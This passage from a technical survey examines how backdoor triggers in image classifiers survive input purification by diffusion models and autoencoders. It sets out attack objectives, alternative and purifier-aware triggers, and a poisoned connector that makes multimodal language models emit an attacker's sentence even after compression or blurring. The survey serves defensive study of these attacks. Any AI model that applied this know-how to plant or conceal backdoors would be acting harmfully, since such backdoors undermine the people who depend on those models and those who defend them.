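Yu and colleagues used both random noise and a cartoon as overlays, which allows a rough test of whether meaningful content survives better. They blended in the cartoon at half the strength of the noise. The table gives ASR after purification, first for the noise and then for the cartoon.

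| Purifier | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | 1.6% / 1.2% | 3.4% / 11.6% | 4.6% / 15.8% |
| DataElixir | 1.0% / 0.9% | 2.3% / 6.0% | 96.7% / 1.3% |
| SampDetox | 0.7% / 1.2% | 2.8% / 10.4% | 97.7% / 1.2% |
| SemPurify | 1.2% / 2.4% | 0.2% / 5.3% | 0.3% / 6.1% |

On traffic signs, the fainter cartoon survived all four purifiers better than the noise did. The same was true on Imagenette with ZIP and SemPurify, but with DataElixir and SampDetox the noise survived much better. A cartoon also has larger areas of even colour than random noise, so it probably has more low frequencies. These results therefore can't separate the effect of the cartoon's meaning from the effect of its smoothness.

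*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested ZIP on photographs from ten ImageNet classes against VSSC, an attack with a semantic trigger. ZIP lowered the ASR of VSSC from 91.6% to 41.2%, whereas a small patch had an ASR of 13.2% after ZIP. This is direct evidence that a semantic trigger can survive regeneration. But an overlay had an ASR of 88.1% after ZIP in the same series of tests, so a trigger doesn't have to be plausible to survive.

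Their own method, TRIM, can remove some semantic triggers. TRIM uses a segmentation network to divide the picture into regions, repaints one region at a time, and checks whether the suspect model's label changes. It then repaints all the regions that changed the label. ASR for the semantic trigger fell to 5.1%, while CA fell from 84.2% to 78.7%.

TRIM depends on the trigger being separable from the main subject. It skips any region larger than a quarter of the picture, because such a region probably shows the main object or the background. It could remove a harmful object beside a dog, but it would skip a car that fills half the picture, even if the car's colour is the trigger. Repainting the whole car would remove the content along with the trigger.

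Rotation is an even simpler example of plausible content. *REFINE* tested a backdoor triggered by tilting the picture, and the backdoor's ASR after ZIP was still 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on 50 ImageNet classes. This is unsurprising because ZIP's blurred picture fixes the layout, including the angle, and a tilted photograph is still believable.

A generator can also turn an implausible trigger into something plausible. *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data* (2023) used a diffusion model to make new versions of poisoned training pictures and trained a classifier on them. Most triggers lost their effect. But a Hello Kitty overlay often came back as pink colouring or patches of flowers, and the new classifier responded to the original trigger in about a fifth of cases. A classifier trained on such pictures can learn the pink as a new trigger, but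 this result doesn't show whether a model that already has a Hello Kitty backdoor would respond to pink flowers.

Style could be even harder to remove, since it is spread across the whole image. In *Gungnir*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used the style of an input image to activate backdoors in image-to-image diffusion models, showing that a network can learn such a trigger. They targeted generative models, not classifiers behind a purifier, so it is again an inference that the trigger would survive purification.

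### Alternative triggers

Input purification doesn't change the suspect model, so the backdoor is still there, and whether it is set off depends on which images can activate it. Even repairing the model may not remove the backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) argues that a low ASR after a repair doesn't prove that the backdoor's features are gone, and describes an attack that reactivates them using only queries to the repaired model.

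*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, March 2026) argues that many different pictures can set off the same backdoor. A neural network compresses a picture into a much shorter list of features before it chooses a label. Abad and colleagues compare this to a hash function, which maps many inputs to the same output. If training has tied one region of the feature space to the target label, patterns that look nothing like the planted trigger may lead to the same region.

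To find such patterns, they first run clean pictures and their triggered versions through the model and average the features of each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a backdoor direction d. They then start from a clean picture and adjust its pixels step by step to increase

J(x) = −(loss for the target label) + β · (features of x in the direction d)

where β sets how strongly the search follows the backdoor direction. The first term rewards getting the target label, and the second rewards getting it in the way the planted trigger does. The main experiments used 200 steps and let each pixel change by at most 32/255 of the brightness range.

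The attacker needs the original trigger to find d and the model's gradients to adjust the pixels. The result is specific to one picture, so the attacker has to repeat the search for each new one. An attacker who planted the backdoor could plausibly meet all of these requirements.

Abad and colleagues then repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 models in two ways. BAN retrains the model while disturbing its neurons, to suppress those that push predictions towards the target label. NAD retrains it to match the internal attention patterns of a clean model. With ten classes, the rate expected by chance is about 10%.

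| Backdoor | BAN: original trigger | BAN: alternative triggers | NAD: original trigger | NAD: alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Overlay | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-dependent | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

These figures are high, though lower than the success rate of over 90% that Abad and colleagues give in their introduction. They also retrained models on correctly labelled pictures that carried the original trigger. This brought the original trigger's attack success rate close to chance for most backdoors, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

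They also tried retraining on the alternative triggers themselves. For the patch, overlay and warp backdoors on CIFAR-10, those same triggers still worked more than 95% of the time.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it doesn't include a comparison with clean models. Ordinary networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, so a search of this kind might succeed without a backdoor. For three of the four backdoors, a standard attack that ignored the backdoor direction made unrepaired CIFAR-10 models give the target label for 97% to 99% of pictures, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. Abad and colleagues checked that the planted triggers had no effect on clean models, but they don't report running either search on clean models.

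The second term in J is meant to address this objection by keeping the search on the backdoor's path, but it only partly succeeds. Abad and colleagues found that moving along d strongly raises the target label's score, so any change that produces the target label, with or without a backdoor, will tend to move the features somewhat along d.

In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) looked for alternative triggers without knowing the original. They put a denoiser in front of the classifier, averaged its predictions over many noisy copies of each picture, and made large adversarial changes to pictures to fool this combined system. With backdoored classifiers, the altered pictures contained distinctive patches of colour. A person then cropped out a patch, or made a new one in the same colour, and pasted it onto other pictures.

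For a five-class ImageNet model with a patch backdoor, the best alternative trigger had an ASR of 89.2%, compared with 72.6% for the planted trigger and 11.0% for randomly cropped patches. In a user study, triggers that participants made with this method worked 97% of the time on backdoored classifiers and 6% on clean ones. These results are much stronger evidence that a backdoor creates extra triggers, at least when the original is a patch. The search used a denoiser, but the final test ran the classifier without one, so it doesn't measure whether the triggers survive purification.

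Abad and colleagues say that defences which filter inputs are ineffective by design against alternative triggers, because these can look very different from the original, so they tested only defences that repair the model. Their argument holds for a filter built to recognise one known pattern. But a reconstruction purifier replaces whatever is unnatural according to its generative model, without having to recognise the pattern. Diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure were originally meant to remove small, calculated changes to every pixel, so they may well remove these triggers too.

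More worryingly, the purifier's own output may act as an alternative trigger. Abad and colleagues assume that a practical trigger still works after small changes, since it has to survive compression and resizing. If so, many similar patterns also set off the backdoor, and a purifier that only distorts the trigger may produce one of them.

One of their experiments suggests how much distortion a backdoor might tolerate. They took the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 pictures and moved them along d towards those of pictures with a patch trigger. At 60% of the distance, the average probability of the target label was already about 90%. If a purified trigger still shifted the features that far, the backdoor would be only slightly weaker. However, the experiment moved the features directly and didn't measure where any purifier would put them.

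### Generators trained on poisoned data

Purification by regeneration assumes that the generator hasn't learned the trigger. *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks* states this assumption and says the trigger should degrade because the diffusion model's training data contains no pictures with it. But DataElixir failed almost completely when its diffusion model had been trained on pictures with the trigger patch.

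The Gaussian example explains part of this. Suppose natural pictures have a variance of 0.04 along the trigger's direction, and a tenth of the generator's training pictures carry a trigger of size 2. The poisoned pictures raise the variance by 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 0.36, to 0.40. With s = 1, the denoiser now keeps 29% of the trigger instead of 4%. A real network can keep even more, because it can learn the patch as a distinct object and redraw it completely.

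Generators can even make a trigger more common. *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023) trained Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on poisoned pictures and had it generate 1,000 new ones. In one test, 73.4% of these contained the trigger, a larger share than in the training data. In *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), a poisoned diffusion model adds the trigger to pictures of the target class, and a classifier trained on these synthetic pictures acquires the backdoor.

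Both experiments suggest a risk for defenders who train their own purifier, although neither used the generator as one. If the classifier and the diffusion model are trained on the same poisoned data, the purifier may treat the trigger as a normal part of an image. It might also add the trigger to clean images, which would make the defence worse than having none.

An attacker who supplies the diffusion model can do this deliberately. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) planted a backdoor in a diffusion model meant to protect a classifier from adversarial examples. The classifier doesn't need a backdoor, because the diffusion model turns a triggered picture into one that misleads the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 11.6% with a clean diffusion model and 81.7% with the backdoored one. Accuracy on clean pictures and on ordinary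 adversarial examples was about the same with both, and purification didn't noticeably change how the pictures looked.

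## Tests with triggers that change with the input

Most of the triggers in the tests above were fixed patches or overlays. An attacker can instead compute a separate trigger for each picture, which defeats many defences that look for a pattern shared by the triggered pictures. These triggers don't necessarily defeat a purifier, because it handles one picture at a time and doesn't rely on a shared pattern. Few studies have tested purifiers on triggers that really depend on the picture, so the evidence is limited.

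### How the trigger comes to depend on the picture

In Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, the attacker trains a classifier together with a generator g, a network that draws a pattern for each picture. Another small network, trained beforehand, decides where the pattern goes. For each training picture x, the attacker picks a second picture x′ at random. In a tenth of cases, the classifier gets x with its own trigger g(x) and is trained to output the target label. In another tenth, it gets x with the trigger made for x′ and is trained to output the true label. In the remaining cases, it gets x unchanged.

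This training would be impossible if the generator drew the same pattern for every picture, because the classifier would have to give two different labels to the same input. The attacker therefore adds a penalty,

‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

which grows when two different pictures get similar patterns. Without the penalty, the generator did settle on one pattern, and the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 10%, the level of chance. Without the mismatched triggers, a trigger made for one picture worked on nearly all the others, and Neural Cleanse easily detected the backdoor.

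With both in place, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.3%, and the classifier still gave the true label to 88.2% of pictures that carried another picture's trigger. On German traffic signs, the figures were 99.8% and 96.8%.

Nguyen and Tran's attacker has to control the training, but the attacker in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) only has to poison some of the data. The attack uses steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures. An encoder network learns to hide a short string in a picture with little visible change, while a decoder network learns to read it back. The attacker uses the encoder to hide a string, such as the name of the target label, in 10% of the training pictures and gives those pictures the target label. On 200 ImageNet classes, the ASR was 99.5% and the CA was 85.5%, compared with a CA of 85.8% for a clean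 model.

This attack does not train the classifier to ignore a trigger made for a different picture. Such a trigger worked only 23.3% of the time on ImageNet, but 98.1% of the time on faces. Li and colleagues suggest that the rate is higher on faces because faces resemble one another. So on faces the backdoor behaves much as if it had a fixed trigger, even though the encoder computes a new one for each picture.

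*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) uses the same kind of hidden string against models in phone apps. According to the paper, the attacker's secret is then the generator and the string, not a pattern. So a defender who gets one triggered picture can't simply copy its trigger onto other pictures to find or repair the backdoor.

### Which assumptions this breaks

Neural Cleanse and Artificial Brain Stimulation search for one pattern that works on every picture. When Li and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their own backdoored models, it produced meaningless patterns. STRIP relies on a trigger still working when the defender overlays other pictures. The overlay changes the content that Nguyen and Tran's trigger has to match, so the predictions become as erratic as those for a clean picture. After Fine-Pruning removed 20% of the neurons in one layer, the hidden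 string still had an attack success rate above 95%, while the rate for a faint patch was below 10%.

These defences sometimes work. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) planted hidden-string backdoors in four networks. Neural Cleanse flagged three of them but couldn't identify the target label. The researchers adapted pretrained networks to a new task instead of training from scratch, which may explain why their result differs from Li and colleagues'.

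Triggers can share a feature even when their pixels differ. Li and colleagues applied their encoder to pictures of random noise, and the backdoor fired on nearly all of them. The classifier must therefore have learned some feature that the encoder adds to any picture. A defender can't find that feature by looking for matching pixels across triggered pictures.

For purifiers that repaint one region, the hard part is finding it. Februus relies on heat maps of what influenced the prediction, and these failed to pick out the trigger in both attacks. Nguyen and Tran explain that their classifier has to match the trigger to the image content, so both matter equally to the prediction. The hidden string is harder for such a purifier to handle because it changes the whole picture. Scattered patterns are less of a problem, since BDMAE stopped most attacks with input-dependent curves and fragments in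 the tests described earlier.

When a purifier redraws the whole picture, a trigger that follows the picture's own edges and textures may survive along with them. But if the trigger has to match the picture closely, slightly changing both could help the defence by breaking the match.

### Are these triggers delicate?

People overlook the hidden string because it is spread over the picture, but it is not a small change, so its invisibility is no reason to expect a little noise to erase it. Li and colleagues measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure on which a higher figure means a smaller change. It was 27.2 for the hidden string on ImageNet and 25.6 for a white square of 20 by 20 pixels. The sum of squared changes is therefore about 70% as large for the string as for the square. The string shifts a typical pixel by about 11 of the 255 brightness levels, and the most affected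 one by about 83.

In the earlier noise formula, this corresponds to a ‖p‖² of about 1,150 for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. With ᾱ_t at 0.5, the divergence between the clean and triggered versions is about 570, so the noise alone would not hide the trigger. A denoiser might still remove it by replacing the fine detail that carries the string. None of the six defences in Li and colleagues' main comparison was a purifier.

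Nguyen and Tran processed their triggered pictures before classification, but only by smoothing them or reducing the number of colours. They tried this on two versions of the attack. In one, every triggered picture is meant to get the same target label. In the other, called all-to-all, each triggered picture is meant to get the label that comes after its true one in the list.

| Processing (CIFAR-10) | One target: CA | One target: ASR | All-to-all: CA | All-to-all: ASR |
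|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 99.3% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| Smoothing, 3 × 3 pixels | 69.3% | 99.6% | 68.4% | 66.6% |
| Smoothing, 5 × 5 pixels | 35.2% | 99.7% | 34.8% | 35.3% |
| Colour reduced to 3 bits | 85.8% | 98.8% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Colour reduced to 1 bit | 22.9% | 89.9% | 28.2% | 25.2% |

The trigger probably survived in both versions of the attack, although the all-to-all version looks much more fragile. In that version, the classifier has to recognise the true class before it can output the next label, and after heavy smoothing it often can't. The attack success rate therefore falls along with clean accuracy, even if the trigger is intact.

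The figures for the target label "airplane" may be a little too high, because the classifier may tend to give heavily smoothed pictures that label even without the trigger. Nguyen and Tran don't report how many smoothed clean pictures got it. Still, this would hardly explain an ASR of 98.8% alongside a CA of 85.8%, so these triggers clearly tolerate some distortion. Nguyen and Tran describe the patterns as unnatural-looking, so a generative model might well remove what smoothing left behind.

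*SoK* gives some contrary evidence. With 2% of the training pictures poisoned, the hidden string reached an ASR of at most 90% and a warp 59%, while a patch reached 99%. A short retraining then sharply reduced the ASR of the string and the warp, even when Abad and colleagues removed no neurons. This shows that the networks had learned these backdoors weakly. A weakly learned backdoor presumably tolerates less damage to its trigger, but these results don't show that changing the picture would erase the trigger.

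The best evidence that purification can work comes from the warp trigger in the SemPurify comparison. It was one of five triggers against which four purifiers had an average ASR below 3% on CIFAR-10. However, a warp is a simple case because the attacker doesn't compute the displacements from the picture.

### Moving patches against Februus

In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) built three attacks whose triggers vary from one use to the next, and tested Februus against them. The first fills a small patch with random pixels. The second trains a generator to turn a list of random numbers into a patch. The third also gives the generator the target label, so that each label has its own patches. All three place the patch at one of several positions.

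| Trigger (CIFAR-10) | ASR before Februus | ASR after Februus |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 100% | about 80.5% |
| Generated patch | 100% | about 81.7% |
| Generated patch for each label | 100% | about 72% |

For comparison, Salem and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.25% after Februus for a fixed trigger. Doan and colleagues published the same figure for their flower trigger, so it may come from Doan and colleagues' network and not from a new test.

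These triggers are dynamic but not input-dependent, because the generator never receives the input image. They are also compact patches, which Februus should be good at finding. The usual explanation for Februus's failure is that the heat map misses the trigger, but that doesn't fit well here, because Salem and colleagues' own heat maps of the classifiers are concentrated on the patch.

The settings are a more likely cause. The training code for Februus was not public, so Salem and colleagues used its released CIFAR-10 models. Their classifier was also a much deeper network than the one Doan and colleagues used. Sun and colleagues later found that Februus is sensitive to both the network and the threshold for removing a region. Salem and colleagues don't report CA or PA for this test, so it is harder to tell whether Februus removed too little or repainted the wrong parts.

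An autoencoder trained on clean pictures worked as a defence against the label-specific patches on handwritten digits, with a loss of less than 1% in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the backdoor's success rate by only 25% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.8%. Shrinking the pictures to half size and then enlarging them reduced the success rate more, to between 57% and 67% for the two attacks tested, but lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points.

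When triggers vary from one use to the next, an attacker whose picture is rejected can put a fresh trigger on it and try again, as Salem and colleagues note in connection with STRIP. The same applies to a purifier. If one trigger in ten survives purification and the attempts are independent, an attacker with ten attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a picture that fails once may be more likely to fail again, but a low ASR per picture is less reassuring when attempts are unlimited.

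### Autoencoders against an optimised trigger

DOORPING, the stronger of the two attacks in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, also changes its trigger, but only while the attacker is preparing the data. The attacker condenses a large training set into a few synthetic pictures over many rounds. In each round, they adjust a small patch to strongly activate a chosen neuron, then add it to some of the original pictures before continuing. Once the data is ready, the trigger is fixed, and the same patch works on every picture.

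The paper tests two autoencoders as purifiers. The denoising autoencoder learns to remove random noise added to clean pictures and uses no information about the trigger. The de-trigger autoencoder learns from pairs of pictures with and without the trigger, so the defender has to know the trigger's pattern and position. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for two networks and two ways of condensing the data, DD and DC. Without a defence, the ASR was at least 99.9% in all four cases.

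| Network and method | CA, no defence | Denoising: ASR | Denoising: CA | De-trigger: ASR | De-trigger: CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, DD | 63.5% | 0.0% | 26.4% | 14.5% | 19.1% |
| AlexNet, DC | 36.4% | 1.3% | 34.4% | 28.2% | 20.2% |
| ConvNet, DD | 47.6% | 8.1% | 28.5% | 6.6% | 15.4% |
| ConvNet, DC | 30.8% | 0.0% | 28.7% | 8.8% | 16.5% |

The paper concludes that the defender has to trade accuracy for protection. Denoising cut the most accurate classifier's CA by more than half. With DC, it lowered CA by only about two points, but those classifiers were already poor. Oddly, the autoencoder built with knowledge of the trigger gave a lower CA in every row and a higher ASR in three of the four. This suggests that the autoencoders were not very good, and a modern diffusion model might give a better trade-off.

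The near-zero ASRs are also hard to interpret. A classifier that is right about a quarter of the time should give some pictures the target label by chance, but an ASR of exactly zero means that it gave none of them that label. Perhaps the purified trigger still influenced the classifier but pushed the pictures towards some other label. The paper doesn't report PA, so it is unclear how many triggered pictures the classifier labelled correctly.

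Denoising didn't always stop the backdoor, either. The attack success rate was still 100% for one combination of network and method on STL10, another collection of photographs, and 85.7% for a different combination on a set of house-number images.

Recovering the final patch may not make a defender much safer, because patches from earlier rounds also trigger the finished backdoor. In one case, a patch from round 10 had an attack success rate of 100% on a classifier trained on the pictures from round 400. An autoencoder built to remove one known patch would therefore have to remove its earlier versions too.

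### When the autoencoder makes the trigger

An attacker can also use a purifier's imperfections as the trigger. In *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023) detect the edges in a picture and paint them dark red. They then pass the picture through an autoencoder they trained to turn such painted pictures back into clean ones. The result looks like the original to a person, but a faint trace of the painted edges remains and acts as the trigger. This trigger is different for each picture because it depends on the picture's edges.

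Poisoning 1% of the training pictures was enough for an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.8%. Wang and colleagues also tried painting only the corners of objects, or mixing in 20% random noise, before the autoencoder cleaned the picture. They recommend changes that cover the whole picture without altering its meaning, so that the autoencoder can clean it properly.

In effect, the autoencoder is a purifier that removes a conspicuous pattern well enough that a person no longer notices it, but leaves a trace that a neural network can detect. This is direct evidence that the residue of a reconstruction can carry a backdoor. But the classifier had trained on that residue. A defender usually faces a classifier trained on the original pattern, here the dark red edges, and such a classifier might not respond to the faint trace. Wang and colleagues report evading four defences, Neural Cleanse, STRIP,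 SentiNet and Fine-Pruning. None of these purifies the input, so it remains open whether the trace would survive a second reconstruction by a different model.

A purifier might also set off the backdoor on clean pictures, though this is only a guess. The poisoned pictures differ from clean ones in the trace of the edges and in whatever the autoencoder does to any picture it processes. The backdoor could be set off if the classifier learned to respond to those general effects and the purifier used a similar autoencoder.

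### A trigger inside the diffusion process

The attack in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, called InvLBA, uses a diffusion model to make the trigger. Its setting is a small training set that the owner enlarges with generated pictures, four for each original. Stable Diffusion, the generator in question, works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent representation. Partway through the denoising, the attacker changes the latent representation z to

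z′ = (1 + w)·z + b

and lets the model finish the picture. The attacker chooses w and b so that another classifier gives the resulting pictures the target label, and also limits how far z′ can move from z. In a test with 20 people, the poisoned pictures were no easier to pick out from clean ones than by random guessing.

The paper calls this a fixed trigger, since w and b are the same for every picture. But the same change to the latent representation alters each picture's pixels differently once the model has denoised and decoded it. The trigger therefore belongs with warps, which also use a single rule to change each picture differently.

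DataElixir reduced the ASR only modestly on all three sets of pictures.

| Pictures (100 originals per class) | ASR without DataElixir | ASR with DataElixir |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.27% | 78.28% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 72.44% | 51.20% |
| Faces | 97.56% | 81.50% |

These figures probably describe a purifier that cleans training data, so they aren't clear evidence that diffusion purification fails to protect a finished classifier. The paper presents DataElixir as a way to clean a poisoned dataset and reports ASR with "data purifying", which suggests that purification happened before training. It doesn't say whether the test pictures were also purified. If they weren't, the classifier received triggers at full strength, and the ASR shows only that it still learned the backdoor from the cleaned data.

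Purifying a training set may be harder than purifying pictures at inference. A classifier trained on purified pictures can learn any faint trace the purifier leaves in them, much as Wang and colleagues' classifier learned the trace of the painted edges. If pictures are purified only at inference, the classifier has learned the original trigger and may not respond to a weak remnant of it. However, a purifier at inference has to work on each picture it receives, whereas training can tolerate a few poisoned pictures that the purifier misses.

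The way InvLBA makes poisoned pictures could help the trigger survive purification at either stage. The attacker changes the latent representation before the diffusion model finishes the picture, so the trigger passes through the remaining denoising steps. A purifier that uses a similar model may therefore be less likely to treat the trigger as unnatural. The paper doesn't test this explanation separately, and the poisoned pictures' unchanged labels could also account for part of the result.

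## Attackers who design the trigger with the purifier in view

Most of the attackers described so far chose their triggers without considering a purifier. Stopping such a trigger is only weak evidence that a purifier would stop one chosen to survive it. An attacker who expects a purifier can test candidate triggers on it and keep one that still works. This is a purifier-aware attack, which most papers call an adaptive attack.

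An ordinary attacker wants f(T(x)) = t, where T adds the trigger, f is the suspect model and t is the target label. With a purifier P in front of the model, the attacker wants

f(P(T(x))) = t

The attacker therefore judges a trigger by the label the classifier gives the purified picture. It doesn't matter whether the trigger still looks the same after purification, or whether it would work without the purifier. If purification is random, as it is with diffusion purifiers, the trigger has to work on most runs.

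### When planting the backdoor, or at inference

An attacker can plan for the purifier when planting the backdoor. They influence the suspect model as well as the trigger at that stage, so they can make the model respond to whatever the purifier leaves of the trigger. This requires control over the training data or the training itself, and a good guess about which purifier the defender will use. Once the backdoor is planted, the attack takes no further computation, and the trigger could be a sticker that an accomplice puts on a road sign.

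Alternatively, the attacker can adjust the trigger at inference, when the model is fixed, which lets them wait until the defender has chosen a purifier. But they have to control the digital picture just before the defender receives it and predict how the purifier and the model will process it. To make that prediction, they usually need copies of both or the ability to send many trial pictures.

In either case the attacker can use a stand-in for the real purifier. How well the attack transfers then depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the real purifier.

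### Planting a backdoor that survives an autoencoder

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a platform for testing backdoor attacks and defences under the same conditions. One of the defences was an autoencoder that reconstructs each image before classification. Against eight attacks on CIFAR-10 that weren't designed with it in mind, the autoencoder lowered the attack success rate by 5 to 88 percentage points. It also lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points.

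For the purifier-aware test, Pang and colleagues used an attack that optimises the trigger and the model together. It looks for a trigger r and model weights θ that minimise

average of [ loss(f_θ(x with r), t) + λ · loss(f_θ(x), y) ]

The first term rewards the target label on triggered pictures, the second rewards the true label y on clean ones, and λ sets the balance between them. To adapt the attack, Pang and colleagues put a surrogate autoencoder in front of the model during this search, so that the first term measured the trigger's effect after purification.

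With a six-by-six-pixel trigger, the adaptation raised the attack's success rate against the autoencoder by 80%. If that means percentage points, the unadapted attack succeeded at most 20% of the time. Smaller triggers gained less, which Pang and colleagues attribute to having fewer pixels to optimise.

They also adapted the attack to three other defences, including Artificial Brain Stimulation, the scan that looks for neurons tied to one label. They show most of these results only as charts, but the adapted attack did clearly better in every case. The results are old, and the autoencoder was a much weaker generative model than the diffusion models defenders use now.

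Evading one defence can make another more effective. When Pang and colleagues adapted the attack to STRIP, which overlays other pictures on the input, they had to train the model to ignore faint copies of the trigger. Artificial Brain Stimulation then found small working triggers for all ten classes, whereas it had previously found one only for the target class. Pang and colleagues suggest combining a defence that examines inputs with one that examines the model. A customer who can only use the model through an online service can't do this, and it is unclear whether adapting an attack to a purifier also changes the model in ways a defence could detect.

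### Adjusting the picture to simple transformations

In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who adjusts the input at inference. In connector-based models, an encoder turns a picture or sound into a list of features, a small network called the connector translates these features, and a language model uses the result to write an answer. Developers often download these parts separately. The attacker publishes a poisoned connector, while the encoder and the language model are genuine.

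Training on one picture, 49 altered versions of it and 450 clean pictures ties a small region of the connector's output to the sentence "This is a backdoor". To use the backdoor, the attacker changes the pixels of any picture, by at most 32/255 of the brightness range, until the connector's output falls in that region. They do this on their own copies of the three parts and don't need to query the victim's system. On PandaGPT, an openly available model, the attack produced the sentence for 99.5% of pictures.

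Wang and colleagues then added three simple transformations in front of the model. They tested pictures the attacker had prepared without considering the transformation, and pictures for which the attacker had included it in the search.

| Transformation | Setting | ASR, attacker ignores it | ASR, attacker allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75 | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| JPEG compression | Quality 50 | 0.0% | 88.5% |
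| JPEG compression | Quality 30 | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Blur | Slight (σ = 0.5) | 29.5% | 98.0% |
| Blur | Medium (σ = 1.0) | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| Blur | Strong (σ = 1.5) | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 6 bits | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 5 bits | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 4 bits | 0.0% | 99.0% |

JPEG compression reduces the attack's success to zero in the third column and barely lowers the quality of the model's captions. The fourth column shows that it gives little protection when the attacker designs the trigger to survive compression. Stronger compression made the attacker's task somewhat harder, but stronger blurring hardly did.

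Part of this success doesn't depend on the backdoor. When Wang and colleagues optimised pictures directly against an unpoisoned connector, creating ordinary adversarial examples, 81.5% of them still produced the attacker's sentence. The transformation tests used only the poisoned connector, so they don't show how much the backdoor helped the attacker get past JPEG compression.

Each of the three transformations applies a fixed rule rather than reconstructing the image. The same input always gives the same output, which makes the transformations easy to include in a search. A trigger made to survive blurring would have passed only the first stage of ZIP or SemPurify, whose diffusion models then redraw the picture partly at random.

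### Diffusion purifiers and adversarial examples

The most thorough tests of diffusion purification against informed attackers concern adversarial examples, not backdoors. The theoretical case for it is that an ideal denoiser turns an input x into a picture u with a probability proportional to

p(u) · exp( −ᾱ‖u − x‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ)) )

where p(u) is how probable u is as a natural picture, and ᾱ is the share of the signal that remains at the chosen noise level. The output should therefore be both natural and fairly close to the input, and an unnatural change should disappear.

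Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, object that a real denoiser is itself a neural network, with errors that an attacker can exploit. Their theorem covers an attacker who calculates how each input pixel affects the classifier's answer through every denoising step. Changing the input also changes what the denoising network does at each step, and the theorem shows that the attacker's search has the same effect as adjusting the network's weights to produce misleading pictures, although the weights never change. The theorem explains what the search optimises but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed, so the evidence against diffusion purification comes mainly from the measurements.

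According to Kassis and colleagues, earlier tests overstated the robustness of these purifiers for two reasons. First, tracing an effect back through all the denoising steps takes a lot of memory, and earlier attacks either approximated this calculation or used faulty code. Second, most tests purified each attacked picture only once, although the purifier is random and an attacker can often submit the same picture again.

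Kassis and colleagues corrected the calculations and counted an attack as successful if any of several purified copies got a wrong label. They also tested a majority vote, in which the defender purifies the picture several times and uses the most common label. The table gives the share of pictures classified correctly, without and with an attack. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. GDMP is a purifier that also uses the received picture to guide the denoising.

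| Pictures and purifier | Every copy must be right: no attack → attack | Majority vote: no attack → attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 89.1% → 17.2% | 91.0% → 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10, GDMP | 91.8% → 7.0% | 92.2% → 16.8% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | 73.6% → 21.1% | 77.3% → 32.8% |
| ImageNet, GDMP | 69.1% → 20.7% | 75.0% → 32.8% |

An earlier team measured 36.9% for the same kind of attack on DiffPure with CIFAR-10, compared with 17.2% here. Each figure comes from only 256 images, but the fall under attack is far too large for the small sample to explain.

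The majority vote helped in every row but didn't make the purifier safe. Kassis and colleagues then replaced the limit on how much each pixel could change with a limit on how different the whole picture looks, using a standard perceptual measure. They searched for smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels. Accuracy was at most 3.1% for every purifier and classifier they tried, even with a majority vote. Smooth changes survive the purifier's random noise better, which fits the earlier evidence about smooth triggers.

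Kassis and colleagues also retested MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the received picture only as guidance. Its designers had reported about 92% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues found that the original test had not traced the input's effect through the guidance. When they corrected this, a majority vote over 128 copies classified 26% to 28% of pictures correctly. ZIP also starts from noise, but that is no reason to assume an attacker can't steer its output.

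### What carries over to backdoors

A backdoor attacker who has copies of the purifier and the suspect model can run the same kind of search. Their task is easier in one respect, because Kassis and colleagues attacked honestly trained classifiers, whereas a backdoored classifier already tends strongly to give the target label. The attacker may also have trained it to respond to what the purifier leaves behind.

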